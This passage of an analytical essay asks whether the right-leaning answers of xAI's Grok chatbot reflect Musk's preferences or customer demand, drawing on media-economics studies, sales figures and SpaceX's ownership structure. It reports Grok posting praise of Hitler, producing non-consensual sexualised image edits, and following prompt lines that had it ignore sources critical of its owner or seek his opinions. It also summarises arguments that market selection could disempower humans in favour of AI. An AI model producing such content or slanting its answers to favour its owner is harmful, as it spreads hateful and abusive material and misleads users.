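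If retrieval is the main cause, it matters who decided what Grok finds. xAI's engineers might have chosen to rank conservative guides highly, which would be a form of design control that is harder to see than a prompt. Or they might have built a search tool that happens to return such guides, in which case the publisher of a Christian voter guide had more influence over Grok's recommendations than xAI intended.

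## Musk's preferences or customers' demand as the cause

In Convovo's election test, Grok picked the Republican in 66% of its answers and OpenAI's model picked the Democrat in 75%. A company with no political aims could have produced a model that answered as Grok did. If most chatbots lean left, conservatives have fewer that suit them, and a company can make money by building one that does. On this account, Musk responded to unmet demand, and any other owner who noticed it would have done much the same.

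There are enough conservative customers to support a right-leaning chatbot. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats used chatbots, including independents who leaned towards either party. Suppose 100 customers are split evenly between left and right, and each picks at random among the chatbots on their own side, or among all of them if their side has none. Five left-leaning chatbots would get 20 customers each. If one of them moved right, it would get 50, and the other four would get 12 or 13 each. This calculation assumes that people choose a chatbot by its politics, which may be true of very few of them.

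Economists and political scientists have tested the same question on newspapers and television stations, where they can compare many owners and many audiences.

### Newspapers and their readers

The best-known test, *What Drives Media Slant?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010), measured the slant of 429 American daily newspapers by their choice of words. In 2005 Republicans in Congress said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Gentzkow and Shapiro picked 1,000 phrases that one party used much more than the other and counted them in each newspaper's news coverage. Each newspaper's score estimates how Republican a district would be if its member of Congress used these phrases as the newspaper did.

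They then worked out which slant would have sold the most copies. Within a city's market, right-leaning newspapers sold relatively better in postal areas where a larger share of political donors gave to Republicans. From these differences, they calculated that the most profitable slant for the average newspaper was 0.460, which corresponds to a district where 46% had voted for George W. Bush in 2004. The average newspaper's actual slant was 0.473. Moving one standard deviation away from the most profitable slant would have cost a newspaper about 18% of its variable profit, though that estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points.

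Readers' politics explained 22% of the variation in slant among newspapers in the same state. The owner's identity explained 4%, though the true figure could easily be zero. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimate that about 63% of the variation in their measure is noise, so both figures understate the real influences.

A newspaper might also shape its readers' politics instead of following them. To check this, Gentzkow and Shapiro predicted each area's politics from church attendance, which a newspaper is unlikely to affect, and the predicted politics were still related to slant. Slant was correlated among newspapers with the same owner (0.29), but mostly because chains buy newspapers in similar places. The correlation fell to 0.09 after adjusting for the state and the local vote. Owners' political donations didn't predict slant.

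If chatbots work like these newspapers, Grok's slant should follow its users' politics, and a different owner with the same users would have chosen roughly the same slant. But the 4% is an average over hundreds of owners, most of whom presumably cared about profit first. A single owner with strong opinions could run his newspaper quite differently without changing that average much.

Gentzkow and Shapiro also warn that owners may influence coverage of subjects in which they have a strong interest. They cite research finding that newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably if their parent companies stood to gain from it. For Musk, such subjects would include himself, his companies and the regulation of social media. Grok's answers could reflect Musk's preferences on these subjects even if they reflect its audience's views on most others.

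### Television stations under a new owner

A change of owner is a better test, because the audience stays the same. On 1 September 2017 the Sinclair Broadcast Group, which has a conservative reputation and makes its stations show centrally produced commentaries, bought 14 local television stations from the Bonten Media Group. Ten of them broadcast their own news. Political scientists used transcripts from 743 stations, covering June to December, to compare how coverage changed at the purchased stations and at other stations in the same markets. News events affected both groups, so Sinclair probably caused any gap that opened in September.

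The purchased stations spent about three percentage points more of their airtime on national politics, an increase equal to roughly a quarter of the average station's share, and about 1.5 points less on local politics. Their language on national politics moved right by 0.023 on the DW-NOMINATE scale, which is tiny compared with the differences between members of Congress but about one standard deviation among local stations. Before the sale, these stations had been slightly to the left of their competitors.

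Viewers don't seem to have wanted this. The stations Sinclair bought lost about 600 households per programme relative to their competitors, and the median programme had about 25,000. The loss could be due to chance, but the estimate rules out a gain of more than about 700. Stations Sinclair had owned for longer drew about 7,000 fewer households than their local competitors. Sinclair's markets were also no more Republican than others.

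Sinclair may still have had a financial motive, since it can produce a national segment once and show it on all its stations. It also gave more time to scandals about Trump, which a purely partisan owner would have avoided. Telling Grok to distrust the media saves no money, because a prompt with that instruction costs as much to run as one without it. So if Grok's political lean brought in no customers, its owner's politics would be a more natural explanation than they are at Sinclair.

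Few viewers stopped watching, probably in part because the broadcasts that carried the political news also carried the weather and sport. Grok's political answers are also a small part of the product, so someone who uses it to fix a spreadsheet may never see its answers about tax policy.

The newspaper results predict that Grok's answers would change when its audience changed, or when xAI learned something new about what the audience wanted, and that the change would be profitable. The Sinclair results predict that the answers would change when the owner intervened, with no gain in users. Grok has only ever had one owner, so its answers can't be compared before and after a sale. The nearest substitute is to compare them before and after Musk took an interest in them.

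### A model with two preferences

A small model shows how owners can matter a lot at one company and hardly at all at another. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for Grok. Let *s* be the chatbot's slant, with 0 for neutral and positive numbers for the right. Customers prefer a slant of *m* and the owner prefers *o*. Moving away from *m* loses customers, at a rate set by *k*, and moving away from *o* displeases the owner, at a rate set by *w*. The owner chooses the *s* that minimises

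$$k(s-m)^2 + w(s-o)^2$$

At the minimum the derivative is zero, so $2k(s-m) + 2w(s-o) = 0$, which gives

$$s = \frac{km + wo}{k + w}$$

The slant is a weighted average of what customers want and what the owner wants. Gentzkow and Shapiro's equation for a newspaper similarly has one term for the readers' ideal slant and another for the owner's ideology. Suppose customers want a slant of 0 and the owner wants 10. If the customers' weight, *k*, is 3 and the owner's weight, *w*, is 1, the slant is 10/4, or 2.5, which is a quarter of what the owner wanted.

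Stronger competition means a higher *k*, because dissatisfied customers have more places to go.

| Strength of competition (*k*) | Slant | Share of the owner's wish that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 19 | 0.5 | 5% |

The owner's effect never quite disappears, but in the last row a test with a few dozen questions would probably miss it.

Suppose that customers want 9 instead of 0, with *k* back at 3. The slant is (27 + 10)/4, or 9.25. The owner has nearly the slant he wanted, but he has moved it only 0.25 from where a company interested only in profit would have put it. If customers wanted exactly 10, the slant would be 10 whatever the values of *k* and *w*, so measuring it could not show whose wishes had decided it.

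Grok's most active users on X may well want roughly what Musk wants. If so, his preferences and their demand would both explain its lean to the right, and measuring the lean more precisely wouldn't show which caused it. The useful evidence comes from answers on which Musk and the users disagree, or from changes that one of them wanted before the other did.

The strength of competition can also differ between versions of the same chatbot. In 2025 the New York Times found that the version of Grok for businesses ran without xAI's political instructions and gave more neutral answers. A bank that uses Grok to answer its customers would soon drop a chatbot that annoyed half of them, so *k* is high for that version. An owner with fixed opinions would therefore keep the business version neutral and let the public version lean. But a company with no opinions would do the same if its business customers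 wanted neutrality and its users on X didn't. The difference between the two versions is good evidence that demand limits what Musk does, but it does little to show whether the public version's lean came from his preferences or from users' demand.

### Who uses Grok and who pays for it

The number of people using Grok's features each month rose 31%, from 89 million in December 2025 to 117 million in March 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Grok is still a minor chatbot in the United States, where 8% of adults use it, compared with 44% for ChatGPT and 24% for Gemini, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026).

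Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026) shows that 11% of men use Grok, compared with 4% of women. This gap probably has more to do with who tries new software than with politics. American men vote Republican more often than women do, but they are also more likely to use Gemini (29% to 20%) and Claude (9% to 4%), and Claude didn't give a single purely right-leaning answer in the Washington Post's test. A breakdown of Grok's and ChatGPT's users by party would be much better evidence of whether Grok has a conservative audience.

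Grok's low rate of paid subscriptions counts somewhat against the idea that its politics sell it, because people whom every other company neglected might be unusually willing to pay for a product that suited them. Fortune (2026) calculates that 1.6% of Grok's 117 million users, or about 1.9 million people, pay for one of its own subscriptions, compared with roughly 5% of ChatGPT's users in 2025. Another 4.4 million people pay for X's premium tiers, according to Social Media Today, but they may be paying for other things on X. The low rate isn't decisive, because many of the 117 million came across Grok while reading X.

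Some of Grok's recent growth is in products where politics rarely comes up. *Grok Bot is growing fast* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Grok's agent, Grok Bot, had 800,000 paid weekly users by November 2026, although Musk called the cost of serving them "unsustainably high" relative to revenue. People presumably pay for an agent to get work done, regardless of its political views.

In the summary of its prospectus, SpaceX lists Grok, its "truth-seeking frontier model", as part of its strategic advantage, along with its computing power and its access to posts on X, and promises "the most objective and relevant insights". It doesn't describe Grok to investors as a chatbot for conservatives. Companies seldom call their own products slanted, so this is weak evidence about what SpaceX believes. But it shows that SpaceX expects to sell Grok to people who want accurate answers, a much larger market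 than the one for conservative answers.

The company could also ignore some of its customers. SpaceX's AI segment, which includes X, had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion, so Grok's survival didn't depend on whether a change to its politics gained or lost a few thousand subscribers that month. Musk may still have cared about sales, since many young companies lose money while they grow.

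### Sales around the changes of July 2025

July 2025 is the obvious month to look for an effect on sales, because xAI changed Grok's political instructions several times that month and Grok was in the news throughout. Appfigures, which estimates mobile app sales, has daily estimates for Grok's iPhone app. MediaPost's *Latest Grok Model Drives Major Subscription Growth For xAI, Despite Concerns* reports some of them, and ProPakistani's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Hits Wild Revenue Spike* (2025) adds those for the day before Grok 4's launch and the day after xAI released its AI companions, animated characters that users can talk to.

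| Date | What happened | Revenue that day | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | @grok praises Hitler; xAI removes the "politically incorrect" line | $99,000 | About 52,000 |
| 11 July | Two days after the launch of Grok 4 | $419,000 | 197,000 |
| 14 July | xAI releases the companions | $310,000 | About 122,000 |
| 15 July | xAI restores the "politically incorrect" line | $337,000 | 171,000 |

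Revenue more than quadrupled within three days of the worst publicity Grok had ever had. This doesn't prove that customers liked the new politics, or even that they didn't mind them, because Grok 4 came out on 9 July, along with a subscription that cost $300 a month. About 1,100 new subscribers at that price, or about 11,000 at the standard price of $30, would account for the whole increase. That many people could easily have subscribed to try a powerful new model.

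When xAI restored the "politically incorrect" line, revenue rose by 9% and downloads by 40% in a day. But the day before, xAI had also released its companions, including an anime character with an adult mode, so the July sales figures don't show how much of the increase was due to Grok's politics and how much to the companions.

Grok's mobile revenue after store fees rose from $2.6 million in June to $6.8 million in August. Appfigures' *Grok's Mobile Revenue More Than Doubled This Summer* (2025) attributes the growth to new features and Musk's promotion of them. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in xAI, links a rise of nearly 40% in mobile use in July to Grok 4 and then the companions. According to Appfigures, revenue grew in every country where Grok earned money in June. Demand from American conservatives would have raised revenue mainly in the United States, so it can't explain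 such widespread growth.

The July figures show that sales survived the scandal, at least for that week. In the model, this means *k* was low. One would expect that whether users liked Grok's politics or didn't care about them, but in either case Musk had a good deal of freedom.

xAI could measure demand directly. As with its comparisons of Grok 4.1 on live traffic, it could give half of its users a neutral prompt and half a right-leaning one, chosen at random, and count how many in each group are still using Grok a month later. If the right-leaning version kept more users, demand would be enough to explain the lean. If it kept fewer and xAI used it anyway, Musk's preferences would be the only plausible reason.

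### Why other chatbots lean left

The idea of a neglected audience depends on Grok's competitors leaning left. In the Washington Post's test, the models of OpenAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and even Gab nearly always leaned left when they took one side. Gab's owner and customers cannot have wanted that, so the lean more likely has a cause that all these companies share. They may have trained on similar text, or the lean may be a side effect of training for accuracy, as experiments with reward models suggest.

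Demand doesn't explain the left lean well either. Adults under 30, who tend to vote Democratic, are almost three times as likely to use chatbots as people over 65, according to Gottfried and colleagues. But Republicans and Democrats use them equally overall, so a company that wanted to attract everybody would aim for the middle. Google seems to have done this, since Gemini nearly always gave both sides. This suggests that OpenAI could have made its model more even-handed too, so the left lean is partly a choice, even if the choice was only not to correct it.

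The staff's own politics are another possible cause. Gentzkow and Shapiro thought this was unlikely to matter much at newspapers. Reporters' and editors' pay came to about a tenth of a newspaper's variable profit, while matching the paper's slant to its readers' preferences instead of its staff's was worth 18% of that profit. Letting the staff set the slant would have made sense only if reporters willing to write what readers wanted cost 180% more than local ones. Good AI researchers are scarcer than good reporters, so their opinions may matter more.

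If training pulls every model to the left, the model of two preferences needs a third term. Let *d* be the slant a chatbot has before anyone adjusts it, and *c* the difficulty of moving it away from there:

$$s = \frac{km + wo + cd}{k + w + c}$$

With the original numbers, customers at 0 and the owner at 10, the slant is 0 if *d* is −5 and *c* is 2. Someone who tested this chatbot would find that it matched its customers' wishes perfectly, and might conclude that the owner had no influence. But a competitor with the same customers and training, and no political owner (*w* = 0), would have a slant of −2. The owner has therefore moved his chatbot by 2, which the tester could discover only by comparing it with the competitor.

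Something like this may explain Grok's result in the Washington Post's test, where it looked nearly balanced while most other models leaned left. But if Grok's customers are further to the right than ChatGPT's, some of the gap comes from customer demand rather than from Musk.

### Timing, single answers and Musk's reputation

The timing of the changes suggests that Musk's preferences caused them, rather than customers' demand, which doesn't change overnight. Grok's answer about the greatest threat to Western civilisation changed overnight after he promised to fix it, and its answer about political violence changed in the month after he complained.

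However, a company can learn overnight what its customers want, and Musk hears from his constantly. X users were complaining about "woke" answers before many of his interventions, and some tagged him, so he may have been responding to their complaints. But complaints came from every side, and he took up the ones he agreed with. When users pointed out that Grok contradicted him, he treated it as a fault in Grok. A company trying to please its customers would also have asked how many had been happy with the original answer.

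The small size of the fixes also suggests that Musk's preferences, rather than customers' demand, caused them. No company could expect to gain noticeable revenue by changing one reply about Western civilisation. Firms do rush to fix answers that embarrass them, as xAI did when Grok proposed executing Trump. But "misinformation and disinformation" is a bland answer that many public bodies would give, and it would have embarrassed hardly anyone except Musk, who owns a social network with a reputation for misinformation.

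Answers that protect Musk's reputation are the hardest to explain by customer demand. The clearest example is the February 2025 instruction to ignore sources that accused him of spreading misinformation. There is still some commercial motive, because Musk is the public face of the company and any firm might prefer its chatbot not to insult its chief executive. The larger weakness in attributing the instruction to Musk's preferences is that nobody has shown that he or xAI's other leaders ordered it. Koch and Posztos also looked for favourable treatment of his political allies in Grokipedia's biographies of candidates his committee had supported, and found none.

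Customer demand may also explain the changes. Musk advertised a "non-woke" chatbot, which is an ordinary way to set a product apart from its competitors, and one of the instructions behind Grok's July 2025 posts was to write engaging replies. X gave him a large audience that was already complaining about other chatbots. He could have designed Grok to appeal to that audience without sacrificing anything for his beliefs.

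But Musk announced the aim in April 2023, before Grok had any customers, though he could have been guessing at what would sell. Once he had advertised the chatbot as "non-woke", people who liked that idea had more reason to try it than people who didn't, and the same has been true of X since he bought it. Grok's users may therefore agree with Musk because his choice of politics attracted them. Gentzkow and Shapiro could use church attendance to rule out this kind of reverse causation for newspapers, but nobody has found an equivalent for chatbots. Even a survey finding that most Grok users are conservative would not show that demand came first.

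Customer demand could explain Grok's general lean to the right, and it probably explains why the lean did Musk so little harm. But it doesn't explain why particular answers changed when they did. Musk's preferences explain those changes much better, especially the change to the reply about misinformation, which few customers can have minded but Musk wanted gone by morning.

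## Market and political pressure on a company with a controlling owner

An owner who changes how a model behaves may not be able to keep the change. If a right-leaning Grok earns less than a neutral one would, competition might eventually force Musk to abandon the slant, or shrink his company until its choices hardly matter.

### The selection argument

The economist Armen Alchian set out the general argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road had petrol stations. Someone looking for the travellers later would find them only on that road, although none had known where the fuel was. Alchian thought that companies survive in a similar way. Those still in business years later are the ones that earned more than they spent, whatever their managers wanted, and newcomers copy them.

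Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and has advised xAI, applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). AI systems vary, new ones inherit features from old ones, and some spread more than others. These conditions are enough for natural selection. A developer that holds back for ethical reasons loses ground to one that doesn't. Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Companies and governments that keep people in jobs AI does more cheaply will fall behind, so leaders may hand more and more decisions to AI even if most of them would rather not.

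Musk can still edit a prompt. The argument is only that if the edit drives customers away from Grok, xAI will fall further behind each year.

The speed of this process depends on how much the edit costs. Suppose two chatbots start with equal numbers of users, and one of them has politics that make its user numbers grow more slowly. Each year, its size relative to the other falls by a fraction *d*. After *t* years, the ratio of its users to the other chatbot's is

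$$(1-d)^t$$

The table shows its share of the two chatbots' users. The numbers are invented.

| Yearly cost of its politics (*d*) | After 3 years | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49% | 47% | 43% |
| 5% | 46% | 37% | 18% |
| 20% | 34% | 10% | 0.1% |

Grok is three years old, so if its politics were losing it 20% of its business a year, the effect should be easy to see by now. A 5% loss would be hidden by the effects of new models, price changes and Musk's posts. Grok's survival so far therefore rules out only a large loss, and only if nobody was covering that loss.

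### Owners who can afford a loss

In Alchian's account, companies that lose money disappear, but a rich owner could cover the losses. In *The Structure of Corporate Ownership* (1985), the economists Harold Demsetz and Kenneth Lehn studied 511 American companies to find out why some have a few large owners and others have thousands of small ones. One reason they gave was that some companies offer their owners something besides money, which they called amenity potential. The owner of a baseball team enjoys winning, and the owner of a newspaper may enjoy influencing public opinion, even if profits suffer. An owner needs firm control to enjoy these benefits, so Demsetz and Lehn expected ownership to be more concentrated in sport and the media, and found that it was.

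That evidence is indirect, since a family may keep a newspaper for other reasons, but the explanation fits Grok well. A chatbot that answers political questions for many millions of people offers its owner at least as much influence as a newspaper. To use Grok as Demsetz and Lehn describe, Musk needed enough votes to overrule other investors and enough money to cover any losses.

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, even before SpaceX bought xAI, Musk held a majority of the votes in SpaceX, xAI and X throughout 2023 to 2025, the period its annual accounts cover. He was also xAI's chief executive, so he didn't have to win a shareholder vote to get a prompt changed.

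The merger put xAI inside SpaceX, where Musk's position is even harder to challenge. SpaceX's Class B shares carry ten votes each, and the Class A shares it sells to the public carry one. Musk has 85% of the votes, mostly from Class B shares, of which he held 93.6% in May 2026. Class B holders elect 51% of the directors, and only they can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. Fortune (2026) describes a letter in which fund overseers pointed out that he can lose his job only if he votes against himself. He can also already vote a billion shares that he will get to keep only under conditions that include a million people living on Mars.

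Shareholders can't easily take Musk to court either. They need 3% of SpaceX's shares to sue its directors on the company's behalf, a stake worth about $37.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation of the February merger.

The letter put Musk's share of the equity at 42%, much less than his share of the votes. If Grok's politics cost SpaceX a dollar of profit, he bears about 42 cents and the other shareholders bear the rest, whereas a sole owner would bear the whole dollar. Investors who expect such losses can pay less for their shares, but nobody has shown that they valued SpaceX lower because of Grok's opinions.

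### Who paid for Grok's losses

After its $6.4 billion loss in 2025, SpaceX's AI segment lost another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Outside investors and lenders covered much of this. In 2025, the companies that now make up SpaceX raised $18.8 billion by selling shares and borrowed $16.1 billion. xAI issued $3 billion of five-year bonds at a high yield of 12.5%, according to NDTV. Their price rose on news of the merger because SpaceX's finances were stronger than xAI's.

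Some of the support came from people and companies close to Musk. Tesla had invested in xAI and exchanged that investment for a small stake in SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Converts xAI Investment Into SpaceX Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). The investment firm Valor leases computing equipment to xAI under three agreements, with payments totaling $20.2 billion. SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments, and Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board.

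After the merger, profits from Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, also helped. In the second quarter of 2026, Starlink earned $1.7 billion while the AI segment lost $1.26 billion, according to The Next Web's *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

So Musk could afford to run Grok at a loss, largely with other people's money. But the losses don't show that Grok's politics cost money. Much of the spending presumably went on chips and data centres, which xAI would have needed whatever the chatbot's politics. Investors may also have accepted the losses because they expected large profits later, which is compatible with market selection.

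### What the July posts cost

When Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, xAI was close to an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for American government agencies. GSA leaders wanted the deal, and when staff asked whether they were sure, the answer was "we gotta have Grok", according to a Wired report quoted by The Independent. The leaders were still asking about progress the week after the posts. But just before the GSA was due to announce the partnership, they told staff to remove Grok, according to Futurism.

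Two employees told Wired they believed the posts were the reason. The official reason is unclear, and Musk's public falling-out with President Trump in June is another possible explanation. The GSA told FedScoop that it treated all companies equally and that the pace of approvals depended partly on how ready each provider was.

The loss was temporary. The GSA's AI safety team analysed Grok 3 and Grok 4 and tried to reproduce the reported problems, according to FedScoop. Then, in September, the GSA signed an agreement with xAI, which offered Grok to agencies for 42 cents each. At that price, the delay can't have cost xAI much revenue, although it may have given OpenAI and Anthropic a head start with government users.

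On 14 July, six days after the posts, xAI announced a contract with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. A department representative told Fortune (2025) that the department was "excited to work" with companies like xAI. Katie Miller, who had joined xAI after working with Musk in government, promoted Grok as the only "truth-seeking" AI available to the government.

Legislators objected, but with little effect. On 21 July, 14 senators and two members of the House, including a Republican from each chamber, sent Musk the letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office published. They asked how xAI kept antisemitic material out of its training data, and whether it planned a version of Grok in which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug". They asked for a reply by 11 August, but such a letter can't compel a company to act. On 10 September Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned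 the Defense Department's contract, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract* (2025). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks.

On 9 July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts because they insulted President Erdoğan, the country's founder Atatürk and religious values. The decision is often called a ban, but it covered only those posts. Turkey would probably have objected to the insults whatever Grok had posted about Hitler.

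Political pressure also worked in Musk's favour. On 23 July Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government, which directed agencies to buy models that were truthful and politically neutral. That gave xAI a commercial reason to advertise the aims Musk had announced two years earlier. The government was also an important customer for his other businesses. In 2025, federal agencies provided about a fifth of the revenue of the companies that now make up SpaceX. SpaceX warned investors that its relations with federal agencies may depend on which party controls the presidency or Congress, so a Democratic administration could put pressure on the company in the opposite direction.

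### What xAI reversed and what came back

xAI reversed its most embarrassing changes quickly.

| Change | Pressure on xAI | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Line telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk and Trump of spreading misinformation, February 2025 | Users posted the wording | xAI removed the line; by April Grok was evasive about the subject anyway |
| South Africa edit, 14 May 2025 | Users and reporters noticed within hours | xAI undid the edit |
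| "Politically incorrect" line, 6 July 2025 | Outcry over the Hitler posts | xAI removed it on 8 July and restored a reworded version on 15 July |
| Old instructions restored on 7 July 2025 | The same outcry | xAI deleted them |
| Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions, July 2025 | Users' videos and press reports | xAI told Grok to use its own analysis |

In each case, users and journalists applied the pressure that mattered. The letter from Congress arrived six days after xAI restored the "politically incorrect" line.

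That line is the only item in the table that xAI is known to have put back, and the only one that carried out an aim Musk had announced. xAI disowned the others as unauthorised, mistaken or unintended. Bad publicity was evidently enough to make xAI remove behaviour that nobody at the top of the company would defend, but xAI only reworded an instruction that Musk wanted. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI later brought back any of the others, because in November 2025 it stopped updating the public prompts it had begun publishing under public pressure.

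The reversals fit Musk's preferences, but a company interested only in profit might have made much the same ones. Praise of Hitler threatened xAI's advertising and government contracts, so the company had to stop it. The "politically incorrect" line by itself had led mainly to complaints that Grok leaned right, and it's hard to find a large customer who left because of it. Market pressure would therefore remove the posts and leave the line in place.

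### The sexualised images

Governments pushed much harder over Grok's images. In late December 2025, X users began asking @grok to edit photos of women, and sometimes children, to make them appear nearly naked, and Grok posted many of the results publicly. In January, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, and the European Commission opened investigations. When SpaceX bought xAI in February, Bloomberg listed growing scrutiny from regulators among xAI's problems.

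The permissive design had a commercial motive. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI had loosened its rules on sexual material while Musk was pressing staff to make Grok more popular. Musk also dislikes restrictions on what people can post or generate. Since both motives favored looser rules, their effects are as hard to tell apart here as they are in Grok's general political lean.

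X first limited @grok's image editing to paying subscribers, but this still allowed the abuse. Within days it announced that it would stop all users from editing pictures to put real people in revealing clothes. In March a court in Amsterdam ordered xAI to stop producing such images of people in the Netherlands without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day.

Musk had more freedom over Grok's political answers than over its sexual images, partly because regulators had powers over the images that they didn't have over the politics. Many countries ban sexual images of children and sexual images of real people made without their consent. A right-leaning answer about taxes is legal in nearly all of those countries, and in the United States the First Amendment would make it very hard for the government to ban one. Musk's votes protected him from shareholders, but not from a court order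 or a country blocking Grok.

### Grok's commercial position in late 2026

By autumn 2026 SpaceX's AI business was growing fast, mainly because it had started renting computing power to Grok's competitors. According to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026), the segment, now called Super Intelligence, took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, up from $813 million a year earlier. It had overtaken Starlink, and Gerut (2026) reports in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* that it includes computing capacity leased to Google and to Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude.

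Anthropic's contract alone is worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). If Anthropic paid that rate throughout the quarter, it provided about half of the segment's revenue. The segment also seems to have earned more from rent than from Grok in the previous quarter. SiliconANGLE reports that new cloud agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the segment's $2.56 billion in revenue that quarter. The Next Web reports that one unnamed customer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5% of SpaceX's total revenue.

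SpaceX also attributes the third-quarter growth to greater adoption of Grok and to its purchase of Cursor, which makes coding tools. But Grok's contribution is unclear, because SpaceX reported $7.02 billion for "solutions and infrastructure", a category that apparently combines Grok's sales with the rent. Advertising brought in the other $538 million.

Musk doesn't seem to think Grok is winning. In March 2026 he wrote publicly that xAI "was not built right first time around". In August he told Cursor's staff that it had "fallen behind", according to a report in The Information summarised in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* (Pearl, 2026). In November he reportedly renamed an AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). The accounts of the August meeting and the group chat come from leaks.

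### Whether the politics are to blame

Grok's weak position gives the selection argument little support, because the evidence mostly points to causes other than its politics. Grok fell behind most obviously in coding, where political opinions rarely matter. Pearl cites a Bloomberg report that xAI employees often used Claude to write code. People who had chosen to work for Musk are unlikely to have used Claude because they objected to Grok's answers about immigration.

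Musk's remedy also suggests that he saw the problem as technical. SpaceX paid $60 billion for Cursor, whereas a neutral prompt would have cost almost nothing. He would naturally be reluctant to blame his own politics, but misjudging the cause would have been enormously expensive. The consumer figures don't suggest a political penalty either, since Grok's mobile revenue more than doubled in the summer of the Hitler posts. In 2025, businesses could already use a version without the political instructions.

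Politics could still have hurt Grok indirectly. A bank choosing an AI supplier may remember "MechaHitler" even if the version on offer would never say it. SpaceX told investors that it had fewer customers for its AI products than some competitors, though it didn't blame Grok's reputation. Good engineers may also turn down jobs at xAI because of the scandals. If enough of them did, Grok would get worse at coding, and its failure would look purely technical. Daily sales figures from July 2025 wouldn't show either effect.

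Software developers' choice of models might show how much Grok's reputation has hurt it. Many developers can switch models easily and pay only for what they use, so Grok's sales could be compared with those of models with similar prices and test scores. If Grok sold much less, something other than quality would be holding it back. If the gap opened in July 2025, the Hitler posts would be a likely cause. Without such a comparison, the best guess is that Grok's politics explain at most a small part of its market position, because xAI started years after OpenAI and ChatGPT was already a household name when Grok appeared.

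Musk followed the market where the commercial stakes were highest. He bought a coding company because coding tools were selling, and he rented out data centres because rivals would pay for them. According to Pearl, he also reportedly told Cursor's staff that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, so SpaceX had to build it before other companies did. This resembles the competitive pressure Hendrycks describes, in which a developer who sees the danger goes ahead because others will.

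### What one exception can refute

One company that deliberately gave its model an unusual trait would refute the claim that developers can't choose how their models behave, even if it later went bankrupt. Alchian's claim that only profitable choices last is harder to refute, because it is about many companies over many years. A company that is still operating after an unprofitable choice doesn't refute it, because the company may not have run out of money yet.

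Grok's politics would count against the claim about lasting choices only if they cost the company money and lasted anyway. They might instead attract customers, in which case selection favours them. Or they might make almost no difference to sales, in which case whoever runs the company can decide. Alchian's standard is lenient here, because he thought a firm needed only positive profits to survive, not the highest possible profits. The July 2025 sales figures fit both possibilities. There is little evidence that Musk knowingly gave up profit for years to keep Grok on the right, which is the case that would test the claim.

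If defenders of the selection argument assume that every surviving choice must have been profitable, nothing could prove them wrong. SpaceX's AI segment survived partly because Anthropic rents its computers, so its survival doesn't show whether Grok's political answers were profitable. The argument needs a measure of profitability that doesn't depend on survival, such as a comparison of how many users stay with a neutral Grok and with a right-leaning one.

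A controlling owner can also delay selection for a long time without stopping it. Musk's Class B shares generally turn into ordinary Class A shares if he sells them, so his control lasts only while he keeps enough of them, which could be decades. By then Grok will have gone through many generations of models, and a yearly disadvantage too small to notice after three years could have become very large.
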